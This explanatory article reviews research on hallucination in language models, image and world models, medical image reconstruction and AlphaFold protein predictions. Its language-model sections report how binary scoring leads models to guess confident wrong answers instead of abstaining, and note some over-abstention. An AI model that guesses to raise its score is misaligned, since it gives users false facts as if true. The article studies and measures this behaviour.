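Ten tests are a small but influential sample. HELM's full collection has hundreds, including a test of social bias in which the correct answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. Guessing also does less harm in some fields than in others. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that attempts that might fail are useful in programming, but that a model should never make up facts. A programmer can run doubtful code to see whether it works, but a reader can't tell that a date is false just by reading it.

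Scoring rules have begun to change. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, includes a "net score" that subtracts one point per error. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that now gives no credit to work containing a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. The rule discourages a model from adding invented details to good work, but a model that can't do the work still gets zero whether it invents something or gives up.

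Kalai and colleagues showed how much the rule matters by running two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| | GPT-5-mini, no instruction | o4-mini, no instruction | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
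| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would have scored −56.2 per 100 questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. With the instruction in both models' prompts, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate one. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

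Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's own figures from the GPT-5 system card (a developer's safety report on a model). In these figures, accuracy differs less, at 22% against 24%, but error rates still differ greatly, at 26% against 75%.

### What changes when the question states the rule

Adding a safeguard against hallucination can lower a model's test scores. Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using the same 4,326 questions. Their safeguard was a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then compares the two answers. If they agree, the system returns the first one, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". The check works because a model that guesses a birthday will often give a different date the second time, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats.

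The researchers ran the models with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then with the scoring rule added to each one. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
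| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows why a developer might reject the check. The check reduced wrong answers, but it also turned some right answers into "I don't know", which lowered accuracy for all four models. With a penalty of one point, the check raised every score, whether or not the question included the rule.

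When questions stated the scoring rule, the check also helped on tests with no penalty for wrong answers, but the researchers changed the procedure to achieve this. If the question said that only right answers counted, the system no longer abstained and instead picked the better of the two answers, which was unlikely to lower accuracy. The result is therefore partly built into the design. Still, if questions state their rules, a developer can release one system that abstains when errors are penalized and guesses when they are not, without losing points on either kind of test.

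The stated rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of one point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the required confidence rose.

The four models declined to answer far too few questions. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. To score above zero at a penalty of three, a model must get more than 75% of its attempted answers right. The check improved the scores at these penalties as well.

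The experiment used default settings and did not equalise costs, so its results can't be used to rank the four models. The check also takes more computation, because it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but a company could add a rule stating this to its users' questions. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach without retraining the model, using prompts that contain the payoffs, encouragement to be humble and truthful, and a request for the model's confidence.

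### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training can encourage false answers even when nobody scores the model's answers. In post-training, a model imitates example answers, some of which contain facts it did not learn in pretraining. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested how such examples affect PaLM 2, a Google language model. They sorted factual questions by how reliably the model could already answer them, then trained copies of the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

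The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they gave more wrong answers to other questions, including questions about facts the model had known before. The increase was roughly proportional to the number of unknown examples learned. Stopping training before the model had learned most of the unknown examples avoided most of this increase.

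Every example answer in this experiment was true. A likely explanation is that the model also learned a general habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge didn't support. The experiment tested only short questions on one model that is now old, but it suggests that teaching a model new facts in post-training can make it less reliable on facts it already knew. R-Tuning, a method first published in 2023, takes account of this by identifying the training questions that a model can't already answer and training the model to express uncertainty about them.

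### Training that rewards honest uncertainty

Other methods change the reward in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the common version, in which a right answer earns a positive reward, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty, λ. If a right answer earns one point, λ works the same way as L, and the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ).

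TruthRL, published in 2025, sets λ to 1, which makes the threshold 50%. The method samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose three of four answers are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, all four get 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. With the penalty, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstention gets 0, so training makes abstention more likely. TruthRL reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning across four sets of factual questions.

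Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers gives the model a single confidence threshold for answering, which may suit a trivia game but be far too low for medical advice. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proposes a method for controlling the threshold more finely and reports that this method largely preserves the model's general abilities.

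Developers can also reward models for saying "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If the reward is too large, a model will decline questions it could have answered.

Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT took a different approach in 2025, training models to state their confidence with each answer. The reward is

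c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3, with almost no change in accuracy.

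Such a model still gives false answers, but with a warning. Kalai and colleagues point out that some people ignore such warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer may be better for many uses.

### How often current models guess wrongly

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

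The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%). This fits its main score of 20 (57 − 37).

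The table shows the same calculation for Anthropic's recent models. The figures for the first two come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its accuracy and its main score of 67.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
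| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer test version) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than its predecessor's because it attempted more questions. Its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by only 1.8 points, so its main score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which answered more often when uncertain and had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than before.

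OpenAI's models moved in the other direction in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. These figures don't prove that guessing has increased since September, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in between by removing questions that had become too easy.

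Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. As Kalai and colleagues note, a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to determine whether it has enough to answer.

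The test uses difficult questions, so these rates don't measure how often a chatbot's everyday answers are false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead examines hallucinations in cases that users flagged. These cases are closer to real use but leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### Whether test scores explain the guessing

Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that leaderboards influence which models and training methods developers choose, so developers are less likely to choose methods that reduce guessing. This is plausible, but their experiment compares scores and doesn't test how developers respond to them.

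Models also guess before anyone has trained them to score well. Pretraining alone produces false statements about rare facts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person, when the prompt lacked the usual chat format. Gekhman and colleagues increased a model's wrong answers by fine-tuning it only on true examples. Scoring may better explain why post-training fails to remove guessing than why models guess in the first place.

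The four-model experiment suggests that the lack of a penalty for errors isn't the only reason models guess. If it were, stating a penalty of three or nine points should have stopped most of the guesses that were expected to lose points. It didn't, so the models either misjudged their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule. Right-or-wrong scoring in training could have caused both problems, but so could a poor internal signal of whether an answer is likely to be right.

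Leaderboards also can't explain why hallucination rates differ between companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same tests, yet their rates range from 4% to nearly 60%. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA. Developers can evidently accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors, or find ways to avoid the trade-off.

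The evidence that scoring encourages guessing is stronger for rewards during training than for public leaderboards. In the TruthRL experiments, changing the reward for a wrong answer changed how often models gave one. No comparable experiment shows what would happen if the main leaderboards changed their rules. Such a change would give developers more reason to train models to abstain, but they would still need to teach models to recognise which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

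## How image models invent detail

Because a diffusion model always produces a complete image, it has to fill in detail even where its training data give little guidance. Some false details arise when the model generates images that fall between groups of training examples. In medical and scientific imaging, errors also arise because models often have to fill in what an instrument did not measure.

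### Samples between groups of examples

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the direction towards more likely data, which researchers call the score. It is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density p:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, studied what happens when a network gets the score slightly wrong. Their simplest training set was 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It contained no numbers halfway between two clusters, a point ten standard deviations from the center of either. Yet some of the 100 million numbers the trained model generated fell between the clusters.

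The true score changes abruptly near the halfway point. At 1.49 it is about −190, which sends a sample back towards 1, and at 1.51 it is about +190, which sends it on towards 2. The network learned a smoother version of this jump, so a sample near 1.5 late in the process gets too weak a push in either direction and can end up there. To check this explanation, Aithal and colleagues generated numbers with the exact score instead of the network's estimate, and none fell between the clusters.

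They call the error "mode interpolation", where a mode is a cluster of likely examples. It became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer of the generated numbers fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the false samples lay only between nearest neighbours. The training data were accurate, so the error came from the network's failure to learn the clear gaps between clusters.

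The evidence is less direct for images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images divided into three columns. The first column had a 50% chance of containing a triangle, the second a square, and the third a pentagon. No training image had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. In a plot of the network's internal activations, images with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. Such plots distort distances, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

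A model trained on 5,000 high-quality photographs of hands against a white background also generated hands with missing or extra fingers. A common explanation, that hands in ordinary photographs are small and often partly hidden, therefore can't fully account for these errors. The paper offers only an analogy with the two squares, and doesn't test whether a six-fingered hand lies between two groups of normal ones.

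At each step, the model's estimate of the noise implies a prediction of the finished image. Aithal and colleagues found that this prediction settles well before the end for most samples but keeps changing for hallucinated ones. They therefore calculated the prediction's variance over a range of steps and discarded samples whose variance exceeded a threshold.

| Data | Hallucinated samples removed | Other samples kept |
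|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

If 5% of images were hallucinations, a set of 1,000 images of shapes would include 50. The filter would remove about 48 of them, along with about 48 good images. For hands, it would discard nearly one good image in five, though that estimate is rough because the researchers had labelled only about 130 hands.

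Another method tries to repair such samples as well as find them. It checks whether the score changes sharply around the current sample and, if so, takes a more cautious step. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *RODS* that, in tests on pictures of animals, human faces and hands, the method detected over 70% of hallucinated samples and corrected more than 25%, without retraining the model.

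### Counting extra fingers

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often diffusion models make such errors by using training images that followed strict counting rules. One set had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon per image, and another had at most one mug, one apple and one clock on a table. A third set had 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. Other programs then counted the objects in the generated images. For hands, the researchers first set aside images too distorted to count.

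| Sampling method | Shapes, wrong count | Objects, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands, too distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, 25 steps | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| Fast method, 100 steps | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Original method, 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

With the fast method, more steps reduced counting errors for shapes and objects but seemed to increase them for hands. Much of that increase arises because the table lists hands too distorted to count separately from hands with the wrong number of fingers, and more hands were too distorted at 25 steps than at 100. Among the countable hands, the share with the wrong number of fingers was nearly the same, at 15.8% with 25 steps and 16.3% with 100.

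The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. With 1,000 steps, Fu and colleagues found errors in 0.6% of images of shapes, while Aithal and colleagues found them in 5% of similar images.

Standard measures of image quality did not reliably detect the counting errors. One widely used measure compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Better scores on it were associated with fewer counting errors for everyday objects but more for hands. Fu and colleagues then trained a model to generate each hand together with a simple mask showing its outline. With one fast method at 50 steps, this reduced wrong finger counts from 16.0% to 9.7%, even though the quality score got worse.

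### Gaps in the data of world models

World models predict how a scene will change after an action, such as the next frames of a video game after the player presses a key. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, from arcade games to robot arms. Its hallucinations were concentrated in situations rare in the training data. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, a model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it was trained on. It may also ignore the player's action, or make the ball in Pong jump back into play after a point.

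Hansen and Wang found three warning signs of these errors, including disagreement between predictions that started from different random noise. Each had a correlation of about 0.80 with the size of the errors.

The researchers then tested whether more data would help. Giving rare tasks more weight in training improved predictions on familiar tasks, but not on ten tasks that the model had never seen. For those, they recorded 50 new runs per task, choosing actions that the model seemed likely to get wrong. After further training on these runs, the score of a planning program that used the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings of human players raised the score to 0.362.

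This supports the view that hallucination in world models is largely a problem of data coverage, although the experiments used only simulated tasks and one fairly small model. The results for the number clusters also fit this view, since more training data made false samples rarer.

### Low probability as a definition

Aithal and colleagues define hallucinations as outputs that have almost no chance of occurring in the real data:

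H(q) = {x : q(x) < ε}

Here q(x) is the probability density of the real data at output x, and ε is zero or a very small number. The definition works well for the clusters of numbers because the researchers chose q themselves.

Scientists usually don't know q, since it describes what they are trying to find out. If they use the training data as a stand-in, the definition again treats discoveries as hallucinations. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) therefore considers Aithal and colleagues' filter too conservative for science, where a sample between two known groups may be either an error or a discovery. Some people are born with six fingers on one hand, but a filter based on a data set without such people would reject every picture of a six-fingered hand.

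The objection applies more to how the definition is used than to the definition itself. If q covers everything that occurs and ε is zero, a genuine discovery is not a hallucination. The variance filter measures how much the model's prediction varies, not q. It might therefore keep some discoveries, but Aithal and colleagues did not test it on outputs that were both new and correct.

### What a scanner does not measure

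Hospitals can shorten an MRI scan by recording fewer measurements, and they can use a lower radiation dose for a CT scan. Software then has to reconstruct the image from incomplete or noisy data.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The two pixels were equal in every training image, so the model returns (5, 5), but the true image is (9, 1). Checking the answer against the measurement cannot reveal the error, because both pairs add up to 10. The training data were accurate and the model learned their pattern correctly, but the pattern did not hold for this image.

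In matrix notation, the scanner is H = [1 1] and the measurement is Hx. The difference between the true image and the model's answer is (4, −4), which adds up to zero. The null space of a scanner is the set of all patterns that leave no trace in the measurement:

null space = {x : Hx = 0}

In this example it contains every pair of the form (a, −a). Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, divide an image into a part that the measurement determines and a part in the null space. For the true image, this gives

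(9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, −4)

The measurement supplies only the (5, 5), and anything else has to come from assumptions or training data. If the left pixel had been four times as bright as the right one in every training image, the model would have returned (8, 2), and the extra (3, −3) would have come entirely from those images.

Bhadra and colleagues also include in the null space patterns that the scanner records too faintly to recover from the noise. They propose "hallucination maps", which separate false structures caused by a model's assumptions from errors with other causes, such as an inaccurate description of the scanner. Mapping false structures in the null space requires the true image, so these maps are useful for testing software but can't be used to check a new patient's scan.

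No reconstruction software can overcome this limit. If pixel values can't be negative, a sum of 10 fits every image from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Those two images are 14.1 apart, so any single answer must be at least 7.1 away from one of them. The answer (5, 5) is 7.1 from both, which gives it the smallest worst-case error, but it is still 5.7 away from the true image.

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for noisy measurements. They consider software whose answers are always realistic and fit the measurement. If several realistic images fit a measurement and the software's answers to it vary little, the software must hallucinate for at least one of those images. The false details can be any size up to half the distance between the two most different images that fit. The scanner can barely detect these details,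 because adding them changes the measurement by at most twice the maximum noise. Reducing such errors requires changing the measurement, for example by recording the left pixel separately.

The same paper proves that, for this kind of software, no false detail can be larger than the greatest distance between two realistic images that fit the same measurement. Researchers have to estimate this distance from the images they have, and Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too low. In the two-pixel example, only one possible training image fits a sum of 10, so the estimate would be zero even though the model's answer was wrong. A rare disease missing from the training data could cause the same problem.

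### Invented anatomy

If the 9 in the two-pixel example is a small bright lesion, the model has removed it from the image. A model that has learned to predict lesions can make the opposite mistake and add one. Rathkopf mentions medical image generators that drew a fracture-like line in an unbroken bone and a lesion in healthy tissue.

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected similar cases in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025). In one, AI software working from a reduced-resolution version of a CT image added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. The additions became evident only when the result was compared with the full-quality image. An older type of reconstruction error, by contrast, appears as streaks that a radiologist can easily see and trace to the scanner.

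Converting one kind of medical image into another can also introduce false details. Software that converted between two types of MRI scan added tumours that were not in the original. Virtual staining software turns an image of unstained tissue into the coloured image that a laboratory would normally produce with dyes. Granstedt and colleagues report that such software has added realistic but false tissue features.

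They advise against generating CT images from PET scans at all. A PET scan shows how a radioactive tracer spreads through the body, while a CT scan measures how strongly tissues absorb X-rays, so more than one CT image could match the same PET scan. More training data could make the generated images look more typical, but it could not supply the missing details of a particular patient's anatomy.

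Errors also occur in synthetic medical images that don't depict any patient, which developers use as extra training data. Some generated pictures of the back of the eye had several optic discs instead of one. The optic disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. As with the repeated squares and extra fingers, each disc may look realistic while the number is wrong.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens program for reconstructing faster MRI scans. New artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, which are sets of images taken with particular scanner settings. Some artefacts in the temporal lobes of the brain could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other images of the same patients showed no lesions there. The 84.8% covers new artefacts of every kind, so it isn't a rate of invented lesions or wrong diagnoses.

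In the same study, 95.7% of the accelerated sequences had the same or better image quality than the standard ones. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* reaches a similarly favourable conclusion about Siemens's software, based on 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients. Four neuroradiologists rated the images without being told which were accelerated. An image can be sharp overall but contain a small false detail, so these findings are consistent with the 84.8%.

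Deep Resolve Boost has FDA clearance. According to *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, it alternates between matching the image to the measurements and refining the image with a neural network. Matching the measurements can correct many errors, but not those in the null space, which have no effect on the measurements.

Such software can still help doctors find disease. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI reconstruction in 47 patients. It found that the kind that also increases resolution improved detection of tumours that had spread to the brain. Granstedt and colleagues explain that processing can't add information about the patient to the measurements, but it can make the information already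 there easier for people to use.

### Testing for invented detail

Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination in a medical device as a plausible error, which may be "impactful" or "benign". An error can be obvious to a doctor but plausible to a patient, and it can matter for one diagnosis but not for another. For example, a false loop of bowel might be harmless to someone examining the spine but mislead someone looking for a blockage.

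They therefore recommend testing how well people or programs perform medical tasks with the images, such as detecting a tumour, measuring it or telling one disease from another. The test images should come with diagnoses confirmed by following the patients over time. Developers should test performance on several tasks, because a change that makes one easier may make another harder.

Another test is to make tiny changes to the measurements and see whether the image changes a lot. Granstedt and colleagues consider such instability a sign that hallucinations are more likely, but note that the test doesn't show whether the resulting errors are plausible. A stable answer can also be wrong. If the sum in the two-pixel example rises from 10 to 10.1, the model's answer changes only from (5, 5) to (5.05, 5.05), but it is still wrong.

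Some developers use a "null-space shuttle", which lets a network fill in only what the scanner did not measure. This would stop the network from contradicting the measurements, but it would leave (5, 5) unchanged because that answer already fits them. It also prevents the network from removing noise from the measurements, which is often one of the network's purposes.

Tests can also locate the parts of an image where a model is likely to hallucinate. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, break images down into features of different sizes and orientations. Using examples for which they have the true image, they calculate an error margin for each feature, wide enough to include the true value with a chosen probability. Only the part of an error beyond the margin counts:

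score = max(|predicted − true| − margin, 0)

If the model predicts 10, the true value is 15 and the margin is 3, the score is 2. Li and colleagues tested this score on software that sharpens blurred images of galaxies and on software that enlarges ordinary photographs. Models with similar accuracy sometimes had different hallucination scores, so average error alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. But the score measures unusually large errors and doesn't test whether an astronomer would mistake them for real structures.

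A medical image that passes a test for one task isn't necessarily safe for every later use. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a hallucination that seemed harmless at first can matter if a doctor later relies on the same image for another decision.

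## Invented structure in protein predictions

Some parts of a protein have no fixed shape, but a structure-prediction model outputs a position for every atom, so for these parts it has to produce positions that no experiment has recorded. The best-known models, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, sometimes give such a region a neat but false structure. Descriptions of how often AlphaFold 3 does this range from "quite rare" to more than a fifth of residues, the individual amino acids in a protein chain.

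### What the archive leaves out

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and a collection of related sequences, many from other species. Amino acids that tend to change together across species are often in contact in the folded protein, so the related sequences contain clues to its shape. The model learns how these clues correspond to real structures by training on the Protein Data Bank.

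Disordered regions make up roughly 30% of human proteins, but the archive contains few of them. They keep changing shape, so X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy can't determine fixed positions for their atoms. Researchers often leave these regions out of the published structure or remove them from the protein before the experiment.

The archive contains few disordered regions, and those it does contain are unusual because they have typically folded on binding to another molecule. The training data are therefore accurate but include little information about these regions in their disordered state.

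### Loose loops and neat helices

AlphaFold 2 usually represents a disordered region as a long, loose loop, often called a ribbon or spaghetti. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, prefer the term "barbed wire". These loops form wide, rigid coils that barely touch the rest of the protein, and they contain bond angles that real proteins rarely have. The team thinks AlphaFold 2 has probably made no real prediction there. A specialist would not mistake such a loop for a real structure, so it works as a visible sign of uncertainty.

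The loops probably form because AlphaFold 2's training favours a single answer with a small error. When many positions are possible, a compromise between them can have a smaller expected error than any realistic shape, just as (5, 5) was the safest answer in the two-pixel scan.

AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model whose training favours realistic answers over compromises. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain that its answers have sharply defined local detail even when the network is uncertain where the atoms belong. This allowed them to drop the penalties that had kept AlphaFold 2's structures chemically plausible, but it also removed a visible sign of uncertainty. In a disordered region, where AlphaFold 2 would have produced a loop, AlphaFold 3 may produce an alpha helix, a regular coil found in many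 real proteins.

AlphaFold 2 can make the same mistake, though. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) describes implausible helices of 100 to 300 residues in its predictions, many with narrow bends and high confidence. Sarti and Cazals developed a score based on how closely residues are packed and compared it with AlphaFold 2's own confidence. In 15.8% of 23,393 predictions for human proteins, at least a tenth of the residues had high confidence but a poor packing score. This percentage measures how often the two scores disagree, not how often predictions are confirmed to be wrong, and Sarti and Cazals lacked labels reliable enough to measure the accuracy of their own score.

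### Training on another model's predictions

To reduce false structure, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, to AlphaFold 3's training data. These predictions usually show disordered regions as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. The researchers call this method cross-distillation.

The loops give the model a recognisable way to show that structure is missing, just as example answers can teach a language model to say "I don't know". They are not accurate pictures of disordered regions, which have no single shape. But AlphaFold 3 could also inherit errors from AlphaFold-Multimer. If AlphaFold-Multimer predicts a helix in a disordered region, that helix becomes part of AlphaFold 3's training data.

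According to Abramson and colleagues, the method "greatly reduced" hallucination. They present the evidence in plots and give no single figure for the reduction. One plot shows the same disordered protein as predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, AlphaFold 3, and a version of AlphaFold 3 trained without the added structures. Another covers the prediction of disorder in 151 proteins with a total of 46,093 residues, all unlike those in the training data.

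The team also changed how the software chooses its final answer. In a typical run, AlphaFold 3 generates 25 structures and ranks them with a formula. The formula now gives higher scores to structures with more surface exposed to water, which favours extended loops over compact shapes. The paper still lists false structure in disordered regions among the model's limitations.

### What pLDDT measures

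AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is an estimate of another score, the local distance difference test (LDDT). The test compares distances between nearby atoms in a prediction with the same distances in an experimental structure:

LDDT = 100 × (s₀.₅ + s₁ + s₂ + s₄) / 4

Here s₁ is the share of distances that are right to within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and the other terms use limits of 0.5, 2 and 4 ångströms. If four distances are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 ångströms, the shares within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, and the LDDT is 56.

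A new prediction usually has no experimental structure to compare with, so a separate part of the network, called the confidence head, estimates how accurate the prediction is. The confidence head was harder to train for AlphaFold 3 than for AlphaFold 2, because diffusion training uses single denoising steps and doesn't produce finished structures. Abramson and colleagues therefore had the model generate complete structures during training, using larger steps than normal to save time. They compared these structures with the true ones and trained the confidence head to predict the errors.

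| pLDDT | Label | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | very high | local structure probably very accurate |
| 70–90 | high | good enough for most uses |
| 50–70 | low | treat with caution |
| below 50 | very low | often disordered, or no real prediction |

A score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance that the structure is right. The score also applies only to local shape, so two parts of a protein can both score highly even when their relative positions are wrong.

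Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's confidence matched its accuracy well, but they tested this on structures from the Protein Data Bank. Their result therefore provides little evidence about the disordered regions that the archive leaves out.

A low pLDDT score can have several causes. Williams and colleagues found two parts of a human protein complex that had low or very low scores but closely matched an experimental structure. Other low-scoring regions, which they call "pseudostructure", looked like helices but had few or none of the hydrogen bonds that hold real helices together. Pseudostructure scores ranged from 20 to 70, so no pLDDT cut-off alone can separate these regions from useful predictions.

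AlphaFold 3's confidence head scores the structure but does not correct it. The model can output a tidy helix with a confidence score of 35 out of 100, and someone who looks only at the shape will not see that the prediction is unreliable.

### 22% of residues or "quite rare"

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) report the highest estimate in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*. They generated 15 predictions for each of 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of disordered regions identified by experiment. They labeled residues with a pLDDT above 70 as ordered and those below 70 as disordered. These labels disagreed with DisProt for 32% of residues.

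Gopalan and Narayanan set aside 10% because DisProt records that those residues can switch between disorder and order. They called the other 22% hallucinations. The hallucination rate was 18% among residues with a known role in a biological process, such as cell signalling.

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which helps run the public database of AlphaFold predictions, gives a much more reassuring account, but it is counting something different from the previous source. Its *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* describes hallucinations as "quite rare" and notes that they usually have a pLDDT well below 50.

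| | Gopalan and Narayanan | EMBL-EBI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 72 proteins, each more than 75% disordered | none of its own; refers to a figure in the AlphaFold 3 paper |
| Neat helix with a pLDDT of 40 in a disordered region | correct | hallucination |
| Low confidence in an ordered region | hallucination | not a hallucination |
| Frequency | 22% of residues | "quite rare", with no percentage |

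The 22% combines false structure with low confidence in ordered regions. The paper doesn't give separate totals, so false structure could account for nearly all of the 22% or very little of it. Low confidence in an ordered region is an error, but it involves no invented structure and is closer to a language model declining a question it could have answered. The definition also misses the low-confidence helices that worry AlphaFold 3's developers.

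The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary proteins, most of which are far less disordered than those in the sample. DisProt had no information about switching for 45 of the 72 proteins, so any confident structure in their disordered regions counted as a hallucination. Some of the worst results came from proteins that do form ordered structures when they bind to other protein molecules. The von Hippel–Lindau tumour suppressor, with errors in more than 70% of its residues, has a well-known structure when bound to partner proteins. FapB and FapC, which had similar error rates, assemble into ordered fibres.

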